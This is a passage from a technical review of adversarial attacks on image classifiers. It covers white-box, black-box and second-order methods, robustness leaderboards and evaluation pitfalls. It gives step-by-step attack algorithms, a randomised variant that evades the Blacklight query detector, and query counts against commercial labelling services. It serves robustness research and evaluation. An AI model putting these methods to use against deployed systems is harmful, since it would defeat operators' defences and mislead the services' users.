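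k-WTA was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Nearly all had come with adaptive tests, meaning attacks that their developers had designed with the defence in mind, and all 13 still lost much of their claimed accuracy. Often the developers had reused an adaptive attack from some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. They mostly kept to plain gradient descent, included the whole defence in the calculation, and used a loss whose higher values really did mean a stronger attack. No single recipe worked on everything, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of test.

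Two of the 13 defenses raise a problem for minimum-norm attacks. One adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much. A Carlini–Wagner example lies just across the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the original label, so the detector catches it. PGD examples are suspicious for the opposite reason, because the classifier assigns them unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed images to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these examples, and none after the attackers also averaged over the noise. The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier can therefore be too small to fool its detector as well, so the robustness of the defended system should be measured by the larger perturbation needed to fool both.

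The other, a generative classifier, gave random outputs. It misclassified some unmodified test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed with a perturbation of size zero by submitting the same image repeatedly. A minimal distance for a random model is hard to interpret unless the tester states how often the wrong label must appear. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required ten errors out of ten. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of random models because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label.

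Attacks adapted to particular defences continue to find weaknesses. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) tests AAA-sine, a 2022 defence against black-box attacks that alters the model's output scores to mislead attackers who rely on them. Its developers had claimed that it resists adaptive attacks. The adapted attack lowers the observed loss until progress stalls for a set number of tries, then switches to raising it. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. The developers of a competing defence ran the test, but it required only a small change to a standard attack.

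### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients: a single-step attack outperforms an iterative one, a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or raising ε does not increase the success rate. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, since it could turn the image into one from another class, so its failure also suggests masking.

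Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such advice into six automatic checks:

| Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Replace the faulty step on the backward pass |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over many points |
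| The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different, harmless point | Keep the best point |
| The best loss was still improving at the end | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails with no limit on size | Change the loss |

The fourth check requires the improvement over the last ten steps to be less than 1% of the improvement over the whole run. If the best loss fell from 2.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and from 1.05 to 1.0 over the last ten steps, the ratio is 5% and the attack needs to continue.

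The third problem was in the attack tools. The PGD implementations in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the run even when an earlier one had succeeded. This mistake makes a model look more robust than it is, and anyone measuring minimal distances also loses the shorter perturbations found earlier in the run.

Pintor and colleagues re-ran the evaluations of seven flawed defences on 100 test images each. Fixing the problems their checks flagged lowered robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. One ensemble of networks dropped from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. The checks correctly found no problems in the original attacks on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one with 48% robust accuracy.

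AutoAttack's own losses can trigger these warnings. On a model that adds a "rejected" class for suspicious images, all the logits tend to become equal far from the training data, so the denominator of the DLR loss is close to zero. APGD with DLR left this model with 20% accuracy, while cross-entropy left it with 2%.

The check with no size limit also flagged six published models that had seemed reliable, each on between two and ten of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong, because they did not go on to find lower accuracy, and an attack that gets stuck far from the image may still work well within 8/255. The result is more worrying for minimum-norm attacks, which have no size limit and may return no distance. Pintor and colleagues also say that passing all six checks does not prove that an evaluation is reliable, because the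 checks detect only known kinds of failure.

### Where defended models stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes most defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model next to AutoAttack's figure.

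Carlini included a copy of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity table in a 2024 test question for language models. The leading entry, from 2023, had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy, and the runner-up had 93.25% and 70.69%. Both were trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Later entries may well score higher. The leader's robust accuracy was 27 points above AutoAttack's figure for the Mądry network, and it regained much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. An attacker could still change the leader's label for nearly a quarter of the images it classified correctly.

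These ranks depend heavily on ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from RobustBench's standard value in 2026, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under l-infinity. Robustness evaluations are also particularly sensitive to configuration and implementation details, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

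## 2017–2026: Attacks that see only the model's outputs

Some black-box attacks, called score-based attacks, use the model's score or probability for every class. Others, called label-only, decision-based or hard-label attacks, use only the predicted class.

A query in a white-box test uses computation on the tester's own hardware, but a black-box attacker usually queries someone else's system. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that time and money can limit the number of queries, and that the system may lock out a user who sends too many. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives the example of Google's image service, which then accepted up to 1,800 requests per minute.

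### The cost of one gradient

A backward pass returns all d entries of the gradient for one query. An attacker without backward passes can estimate entry i by a finite difference:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ changes only entry i, and h is a small number. In the curved example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², starting from (0.5, 0.5), raising the second coordinate by 0.1 gives 2.31 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 3.11. The estimated slope is (2.31 − 3.11)/0.2 = −4, which matches the true slope exactly.

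Estimating the slope for each entry takes two queries. A 224-by-224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, or nearly three hours at 1,800 requests per minute. A 40-step PGD attack, which takes 80 queries in the white-box setting, would need 12 million queries and more than four and a half days. Reusing f(x) in place of one of the two values would halve these figures but make the slopes less accurate.

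### Estimating a few entries at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), named for zeroth-order optimisation, minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective by updating a few coordinates at a time. Each iteration picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates them using Adam. The attack uses log-probabilities because the difference between two of them equals the difference between the two logits. The attacker can therefore recover the margin from a service that reveals only probabilities, unless one of them has been rounded to zero.

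Combined with f(x), which is the same for every entry, these queries also give the second derivative with respect to each entry. In the example it is (2.31 − 2 × 2.75 + 3.11)/0.1² = −8. A version of ZOO that used these second derivatives for Newton steps generally took longer than the Adam version and found larger perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, untargeted ZOO succeeded on every image with an average l2 distance of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report iterations and running times instead of queries, but 1,000 iterations take 256,000 queries, and the attack tries up to nine values of the penalty weight c. For the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, they optimised a 32-by-32 perturbation and enlarged it to 299 by 299. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, with an average distance of 1.20,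 about three times the white-box figure. A targeted attack on one difficult image first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every entry in each probe. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used them to estimate a gradient and then took projected steps as in PGD. They also designed versions for services that return only the top few classes. An early version of the work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), derives the estimate from the average loss F over random points around x. For Gaussian noise u with scale σ, the gradient of this average is

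the average of F(x + σu) u / σ.

The formula contains no derivative of the model, so the attacker can approximate it with queries. If the probes come in opposite pairs, the estimate from n pairs is

(1/2σn) × the sum of [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The NES gradient estimate is very noisy, but for l-infinity attacks it is more useful than exact slopes for a few input entries. Suppose the score is a linear function of a 224-by-224 color image, with weights of equal magnitude, and the attacker has 100 queries. Finite differences reveal the signs of 50 weights, and moving those 50 entries by ε produces 0.03% of the score change from a full gradient-sign step. NES gets each sign right only 50.7% of the time, but it moves all 150,528 entries and produces about 1.5% of the full step's change. With 10,000 queries, finite differences produce 3.3% of that change and NES about 14%.

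That may be enough for an undefended network. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the iterated sign attack changed ImageNet labels with perturbations averaging 0.004 in l-infinity size, while black-box tests on ImageNet commonly allow 0.05. If the network responded linearly, a perturbation of size 0.05 would need only 8% of the effect of a full sign step of that size to change the label.

### Square Attack

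Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, stopped estimating gradients altogether. Square Attack is a random search that keeps any change that lowers the margin. The l-infinity version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's colour values by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and reset its perturbation to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel.
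3. Query the model. If the margin has fallen, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224-by-224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer applies small filters to square patches of the image. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 patches, while a 3-by-12 strip with the same area contains 10. In one test on ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs averaged 401 queries, and the final version with squares averaged 73.

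Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Bandits, a successor to NES, estimates gradients with coarse patterns of noise. SignHunter flips the signs of whole blocks of the perturbation.

| Attack | Inception v3: success | Mean queries | Median queries | ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | Median queries |
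|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 | 98.6% | 727 | 136 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 | 99.9% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 | 100% | 73 | 11 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on a third network, VGG-16, so its starting stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

The query counts cover only successful attacks, which lowers the average for an attack that fails on hard images. In the l2 test on Inception v3, an attack called SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

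Like PGD, Square Attack has a fixed budget, so finding a minimal distance requires a search over ε.

### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

For almost all inputs, a small enough change leaves the label the same, so finite differences are zero and give a label-only attack no direction to follow. These attacks therefore start from an image that the model already mislabels, however far it is from the original, and move it closer to the original. The attacker always has a successful perturbation and uses more queries to shrink it, so most label-only attacks are minimum-norm attacks.

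Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary by trial and error. It tries a random step that would bring the adversarial image closer to the original, keeps the step if the label is still wrong, and adjusts the step size. They reported perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but the attack needs a great many queries because it discards every rejected step.

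HopSkipJump uses the rejected probes too. Its l2 version has five steps:

1. Blend the original image with random noise until the label changes.
2. Search by bisection along the line back to the original until the image lies very close to the boundary.
3. Send B probes a tiny distance from this point, in random directions u. Score each probe +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is the original one, then average the scores times the directions. The result estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.
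4. Step along the normal, away from the original class. In iteration t, the first step length to try is the current distance from the original divided by √t. Halve the step until the label is wrong.
5. Return to step 2 from the new point.

The estimate in step 3 works because the two labels appear about equally often close to the boundary, and each label shows which side a probe fell on. The attack subtracts the mean score first, in case one side is more common. With 100 probes on a 224-by-224 image, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals is about 0.021. A score-based attacker would get about 0.026 from the same probes, so at the boundary a label provides most of the directional information that a score does. Label-only attacks need more queries largely because they have to find the boundary and stay near it.

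On the curved example, suppose the search starts far out on the first axis and first meets the boundary at (1.732, 0.5), a distance of 1.232. With an exact normal, the next three iterations reduce the distance to 0.743, 0.569 and 0.511, compared with a minimum of 0.464.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, with the true gradient and suitable step sizes, the perturbation becomes perpendicular to the boundary. A minimal perturbation must also end on the boundary, which the bisection ensures. They say a bad starting image can still trap a targeted attack in a poor local minimum.

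Iteration t uses 100√t probes, so 1,000 queries allow about five iterations and 20,000 allow about 42. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet classifiers. The Opt attack (2018) searches over directions and estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
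|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations with 5,000 queries than the other attacks did with 20,000. Targeted attacks are much harder. On ImageNet, the median perturbation for targeted HopSkipJump was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

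With random targets on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reached a median perturbation of 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.33 for random targets on a different network, and its default settings allow 18,000 queries. By 2019, a label-only attack could therefore rival a long white-box search on small images, though faster white-box attacks already existed.

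### Using the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump keeps most of its old direction at each step. This would be unnecessary if the boundary were flat, because the nearest boundary point would lie along the normal from the original image. GeoDA, a 2020 attack by Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, estimates the normal at a boundary point and searches from the original image in that direction. On the curved example, one step from (1.732, 0.5) reduces the distance from 1.232 to 0.536, and a second reduces it to 0.465, almost the minimum.

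This again assumes an exact normal. If the cosine between the estimated and true normals is 0.021, a flat boundary is nearly 50 times as far away along the estimated direction as along the true one. Restricting the probes to coarse patterns, with 3,072 dimensions instead of 150,528, raises the cosine from 100 probes to about 0.14, measured against the part of the normal that those patterns can represent.

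*SurFree* (2020) describes an attack that does not estimate the boundary's normal. It starts from the current boundary point, at distance r from the original image, and picks a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. It then searches the plane spanned by the line and this direction, along the circle that has the line as its diameter. A point on the circle at an angle θ to the line, as seen from the original image, is r cos θ from the original, so any other misclassified point on the circle is closer than the current one. In the example, r is 1.232. The points at 45° and 60° are misclassified, at distances of 0.871 and 0.616. The point at 75° is at a distance of 0.319, which is below the minimum, so it cannot be misclassified. The search has halved the distance with three queries.

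An input with two coordinates has only one plane to search, and that plane contains the best direction. In a large image, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so each plane offers a much smaller gain. Even so, according to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, SurFree's distances fall faster than GeoDA's over the first 750 queries, when attacks that estimate normals are still using most of their queries on probes. *CGBA* (2023) combines plane search with normal estimation by searching along a semicircle in the plane that contains the estimated normal, so it meets a boundary point even where the boundary bends. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also estimates the boundary's curvature during the attack.

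### Searching over signs

For l-infinity, a label-only attacker can search only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, since successful perturbations tend to change nearly every entry by the maximum allowed amount. RayS, from 2020, starts with all +1s. It flips the signs of one half of the entries, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip if the distance to the boundary, measured by bisection, is shorter in the new direction.

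*ADBA* (2024) replaces most of these measurements with comparisons. Suppose the boundary lies at 0.030 in one direction and 0.042 in another. A perturbation of size 0.035 changes the label only in the first direction, so two queries show which direction is better. Bisection from 1 down to a precision of 0.001 would take ten queries per direction. If both directions succeed, ADBA tests a smaller size, and if neither does, it keeps its current direction.

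Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, explain why this kind of search works and present a faster version, DPAttack. They compare the search direction with the sign of the true gradient, the direction FGSM uses. Random guessing would take too many tries. By their bound, about 15 trillion random sign patterns would be enough, for a CIFAR-10 image, to give an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1, though this is probably far more than necessary. A normal approximation gives about 50 million when the gradient is spread over many entries, which is still impractical.

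Searching in blocks is much more efficient. Liu and colleagues prove that the agreement between RayS's final direction and the gradient's signs is at least

(‖g‖₁ / G) × (1 − ϖ),

where g is the gradient, G is an upper limit on the size of its entries and ϖ adds up the losses from choosing a worse block than the best one available in each round. The bound is useful only if ϖ is well below 1. It also compares RayS with FGSM's single step, and that step itself can point in a poor direction when the boundary curves.

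DPAttack changes both the starting direction and the blocks. It splits the image into small squares, converts each into frequencies as JPEG compression does, and measures how much each frequency varies across the image. It then draws noise with the same variances, converts it back to pixels and keeps only the signs, all without using any queries. Networks tend to be sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images, so these signs usually match the gradient's better than random signs do. The attack then flips each run of equal signs as one block, which leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 blocks instead of about 150,000 separate entries.

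The better start shows in measurements on ResNet-50:

| Starting direction | Average l-infinity distance to the boundary | Average l2 distance | Average curvature | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 | 58,736 | 49,404 |
| Image from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 | 57,873 | 47,068 |
| RayS | 0.518 | 147.8 | 58,167 | 45,454 |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 114.9 | 39,408 | 33,592 |
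| DPAttack | 0.078 | 28.9 | 68,502 | 54,743 |

Liu and colleagues take higher curvature to mean that the search will progress faster. The curvatures are weaker evidence than the distances. DPAttack's median curvature is only 11% higher than that of Gaussian noise, while its average l-infinity distance is less than a quarter of the distance for noise. The figures for RayS and ADBA also differ considerably, although both attacks start with all +1s, so the figures must partly depend on how each attack locates the boundary.

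Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, flipping these runs needs fewer queries than splitting the image into equal halves. For each block of equal gradient signs, the old method needs about log₂(d/block size) tests, which they measured at 16 to 17 for the strongest gradient entries, while the new method needs about one. But those entries change sign almost pixel by pixel, so there are many blocks, and recovering every sign would still take too many queries. The attack is practical because matching some of the signs is often enough. Earlier tests of SignHunter had success rates above 70% with only the signs of the strongest 20% to 30% of gradient entries.

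These are success rates in per cent on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05:

| Maximum queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 200 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is large at 50 queries and small at 500. With fewer than 20 queries, this version usually fails because it uses about 15 to choose the size of its squares. Each rate comes from 200 images, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

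The figures in the HopSkipJump column look too low. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had measured a median l-infinity distance of 0.017 for their attack after 5,000 queries, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so more than half of their images were within 0.05, compared with 21% here. The two teams may have used different settings, and the comparison with ADBA is probably more reliable.

With a limit of 5,000 queries, successful DPAttack runs on ResNet-50 took an average of 180 queries and a median of 39, while ADBA took an average of 249 and a median of 102. Square Attack, which uses the full scores, had needed an average of 73 and a median of 11 at the same perturbation limit. The tests used different images, but they suggest that an attacker without the scores now needs only about three times as many queries as one with them. Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack on commercial image-labelling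 services, where it typically needed 10 to 20 queries.

### Masked gradients

Masked gradients stop only some black-box attacks. Against the earlier defence that rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1, ZOO changes a coordinate by 0.0001, which usually leaves the rounded value and the score unchanged, so its estimated slope is zero, as in a white-box attack. Square Attack changes coordinates by up to 2ε and uses only whether the margin has fallen. If ε is 0.36, its changes easily cross the rounding steps.

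Square Attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did on two MNIST networks tested by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues had trained the first against l-infinity perturbations, and its gradients are misleading under l2. With l2 perturbations limited to 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, Bandits, which estimates gradients, left 32.4%, and Square Attack left 2.4% within 10,000 queries. The second network was trained to keep its logits small. PGD left 70.6% accuracy with one start and 5.0% with 10,000 starts, while Square Attack left 2.6% in a single run of at most 20,000 queries.

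Labels are even harder to mask. Defensive distillation hides the loss gradient, which label-only attacks don't use. One such attack, HopSkipJump, fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000, at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Defences that distort only the scores, such as AAA-sine, have no effect on label-only attacks if the labels stay the same.

### Adversarial training

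Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, so it also makes black-box attacks harder. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%. On a similar CIFAR-10 model, the rates were 21.0% and 20.0%. DPAttack's advantage almost disappears here, perhaps because a good first direction matters less when the boundary is far away and the attack has to change direction before reaching it.

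With enough queries, black-box attacks can nearly match white-box results on these models. On the Mądry MNIST network at a perturbation limit of 0.3, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result at the time, using 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for the white-box basic iterative method. With few queries, black-box attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, as Square Attack's short run in AutoAttack did on the Mądry CIFAR-10 network.

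### Random outputs

Randomness makes individual answers unreliable. If a service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its scores, ZOO's probe size of 0.0001 produces an error of about 70 in each estimated slope, which hides any realistic slope. Using larger probes or averaging repeated queries reduces this error.

Bisection is the weak point of label-only attacks, because one wrong answer near the boundary can send the search into the wrong half of the interval. If an answer is right 90% of the time, the majority of five repeats is right 99% of the time, but this takes five times as many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright met this problem with region-based classification, a defence that takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the image. The randomness increased the number of queries their HopSkipJump attack needed but did not prevent it. After they made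 the bisection less precise, HopSkipJump fooled the defended MNIST model on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. It needed 10,000 to 50,000 queries to match a white-box attack adapted to the defence.

Another possible obstacle they name is an extra "unknown" class for inputs that the model is unsure about. This class would separate the ordinary classes with a band where the model's answers reveal little about the original boundary.

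### Detecting streams of similar queries

All these attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. A detector can look for that pattern without changing the model. One such detector, Blacklight, computes a short fingerprint of each input and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints match recent ones. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, ending each attack at the first alarm. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA on every image, after an average of nine, five and two queries respectively, and none of the three attacks succeeded on any image. An alarm can get an attacker's account blocked, so needing fewer queries does not help if the first few already look alike.

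Blacklight also detected the standard versions of DPAttack on more than three quarters of the images. A randomised variant was never detected and fooled the model on about 43% of images within 100 queries, so an operator cannot rely on fingerprint matching alone.

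## 2018–2022: Second-order attacks

A gradient attack treats the model as linear over each step. Second-order attacks also estimate how the gradient changes, so they can adjust for a boundary that the linear estimate would miss or overshoot. L-BFGS already estimated some of this curvature from past gradients, and from 2018 researchers tried to measure it directly. The measurements require extra passes through the model, and in the published tests they gave little advantage over many short gradient steps.

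### The quadratic model

Close to x, the quadratic model of a function f is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The first two terms are the linear approximation that DeepFool uses, and the third corrects it for curvature. The function can be the margin, which the attacker wants to lower, or the loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

For the curved example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂² the model is exact, because f is itself quadratic. At (0.5, 0.5), g is (−1, −4) and H has −2 and −8 on its diagonal. The gradient at the end point is g + Hδ, so the perpendicular condition δ = −λ∇f(x + δ) becomes

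(I + λH)δ = −λg,

where I is the identity matrix. The two entries are then δ₁ = λ/(1 − 2λ) and δ₂ = 4λ/(1 − 8λ). Only λ is unknown, and raising it from zero until f reaches zero gives λ ≈ 0.0598. This gives the true minimum, (0.068, 0.459), with a length of 0.464. DeepFool's linear step was 0.667 long.

### How curvature shortens the minimal step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive a formula for the shortest l2 step under the quadratic model. They work with the loss and call the input misclassified once the loss passes a threshold. Let c be the gap between the current loss and that threshold, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. If the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature, a step of length r raises the loss by ‖g‖r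 + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives

r = (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With a gradient of length 1 and a gap of 0.5, the step shrinks as the curvature grows:

| Curvature ν | Minimal step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.414 |
| 5 | 0.290 |

If the gradient does not point along the direction of strongest curvature, the formula gives only a lower bound on the minimal perturbation size, because no single direction has both the steepest slope and the strongest curvature. Moving only along the direction of strongest curvature gives an upper bound, with ‖g‖ replaced by the slope in that direction. On the curved example, with −f as the loss, the lower bound is 0.461 and the upper bound is 0.468.

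On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of strongest curvature for an ordinary network. It rose to 0.90 after they trained the network further on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. For ν = 5 in the table, the minimal step is between 0.290 and 0.369 when the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.290 and 0.302 when it is 0.90. These bounds hold for the quadratic model but may not hold for the network.

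### Training for low curvature

The extra adversarial training also made the loss much flatter around test images, so an attacker gained less from taking more steps. At an l-infinity limit of 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the retrained network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the Hessian adds little to the gradient, at least over such short distances. At 8/255, the gap between the same two attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues had been about ten percentage points.

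To test whether the flatness itself causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the training loss:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

Here z is a vector of length 1 in the gradient-sign direction, and h is 1.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The penalty is large when the gradient changes a lot over that short distance. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of such training, with 20-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack:

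| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Low curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though not all of it. Masked gradients are unlikely to explain the CURE results, because an attack that estimates gradients from outputs left the wide network with 44.5% accuracy, higher than the 41.1% left by 100 steps of PGD. These tests predate AutoAttack, which has often reduced accuracy further than PGD.

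### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

For a 224-by-224 colour image, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries and would fill some 90 gigabytes. Attackers avoid storing it by computing only its product with a chosen vector v:

Hv ≈ [∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x)] / h.

If the attacker already has the gradient at x, each Hessian-vector product takes one more forward and backward pass, or two queries. In the curved example, with v = g = (−1, −4) and h = 0.1, the new point is (0.4, 0.1) and the gradient there is (−0.8, −0.8). The formula then gives the exact product, Hg = (2, 32).

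Power iteration finds the direction of strongest curvature by repeated multiplication. Starting from (1, 1), the example gives (−2, −8), then (4, 64), then (−8, −512). After three products, or six queries, the vector lies almost entirely along the second axis.

The same products can be used to solve Hs = g for s, the equation behind Newton's method. The solver finds the best combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, up to some small number of products. These combinations form a Krylov subspace. In two dimensions, g and Hg are enough, and the exact solution (0.5, 0.5) equals −0.625g − 0.0625Hg. For a CIFAR-10 image, an exact solution could take up to 3,072 products, so attacks stop much earlier and use an approximation. The conjugate gradient method, a common solver of this type, improves the solution one direction at a time without undoing earlier progress. It normally requires a Hessian with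 no negative eigenvalues.

### Why ReLU logits have no Hessian to use

A ReLU network's logits are linear within each region, so their Hessian is zero except on the borders between regions, where it is undefined. The training loss still curves within a region because the softmax is nonlinear. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove that, almost everywhere, the loss Hessian of such networks has no negative eigenvalues, which allows the use of conjugate gradients, and that its rank is at most the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the loss therefore curves in at most ten independent directions, out of 3,072 input dimensions.

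Within one linear region of a two-class classifier, the loss Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of the margin and p is the probability of the correct class. The loss therefore curves only along w. The loss gradient lies along the same line, so the Hessian adds no information about which direction to perturb the input.

An exact Hessian misses the bends that change the distance to the boundary, because they lie between regions. Suppose a margin starts at 2 and falls with slope −1 up to a distance of 0.5 and with slope −3 after that. It reaches zero at a distance of 1, but the linear estimate of that distance is 2, and the Hessian at the start is zero, so it doesn't correct the estimate. A finite difference with h = 0.1 also gives zero. With h = 1, it compares slopes of −1 and −3 and gives a curvature of −2, and the quadratic model 2 − r − r² then reaches zero at exactly 1. The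 exact match is a coincidence, but a wide finite difference can detect a bend that a narrow one misses. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a fairly large h for their curvature measurements.

### The trust-region attack

A trust region is a small region around the current point within which an optimiser relies on its model of the function. Yao and colleagues built an attack on this idea, with the difference between the original class's logit and a wrong class's logit as the function to lower:

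1. Choose a wrong class, usually the one whose linearised boundary is nearest.
2. Within the current radius, find the step for which the quadratic model predicts the largest fall.
3. Take the step, clip the pixels to the valid range, and divide the actual fall by the predicted one.
4. Enlarge the radius if the ratio is above 0.9, shrink it if the ratio is below 0.5, and otherwise leave it alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

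The Hessian term is zero for networks with ReLU units, so the attack omits it. The l2 step then follows the gradient for the full radius, and the l-infinity step follows the sign of the gradient. The attack's main results therefore come from a first-order method with controlled step lengths.

Short steps alone help a good deal on the curved example. With a fixed l2 radius of 0.1, the label changes after five steps, and the total perturbation has length 0.500, 8% above the minimum. This takes 11 queries, compared with three for DeepFool's longer single step. As the radius shrinks, the perturbation length approaches 0.4642, within 0.1% of the minimum. The attack follows the curvature without measuring it because it recomputes the gradient after each step.

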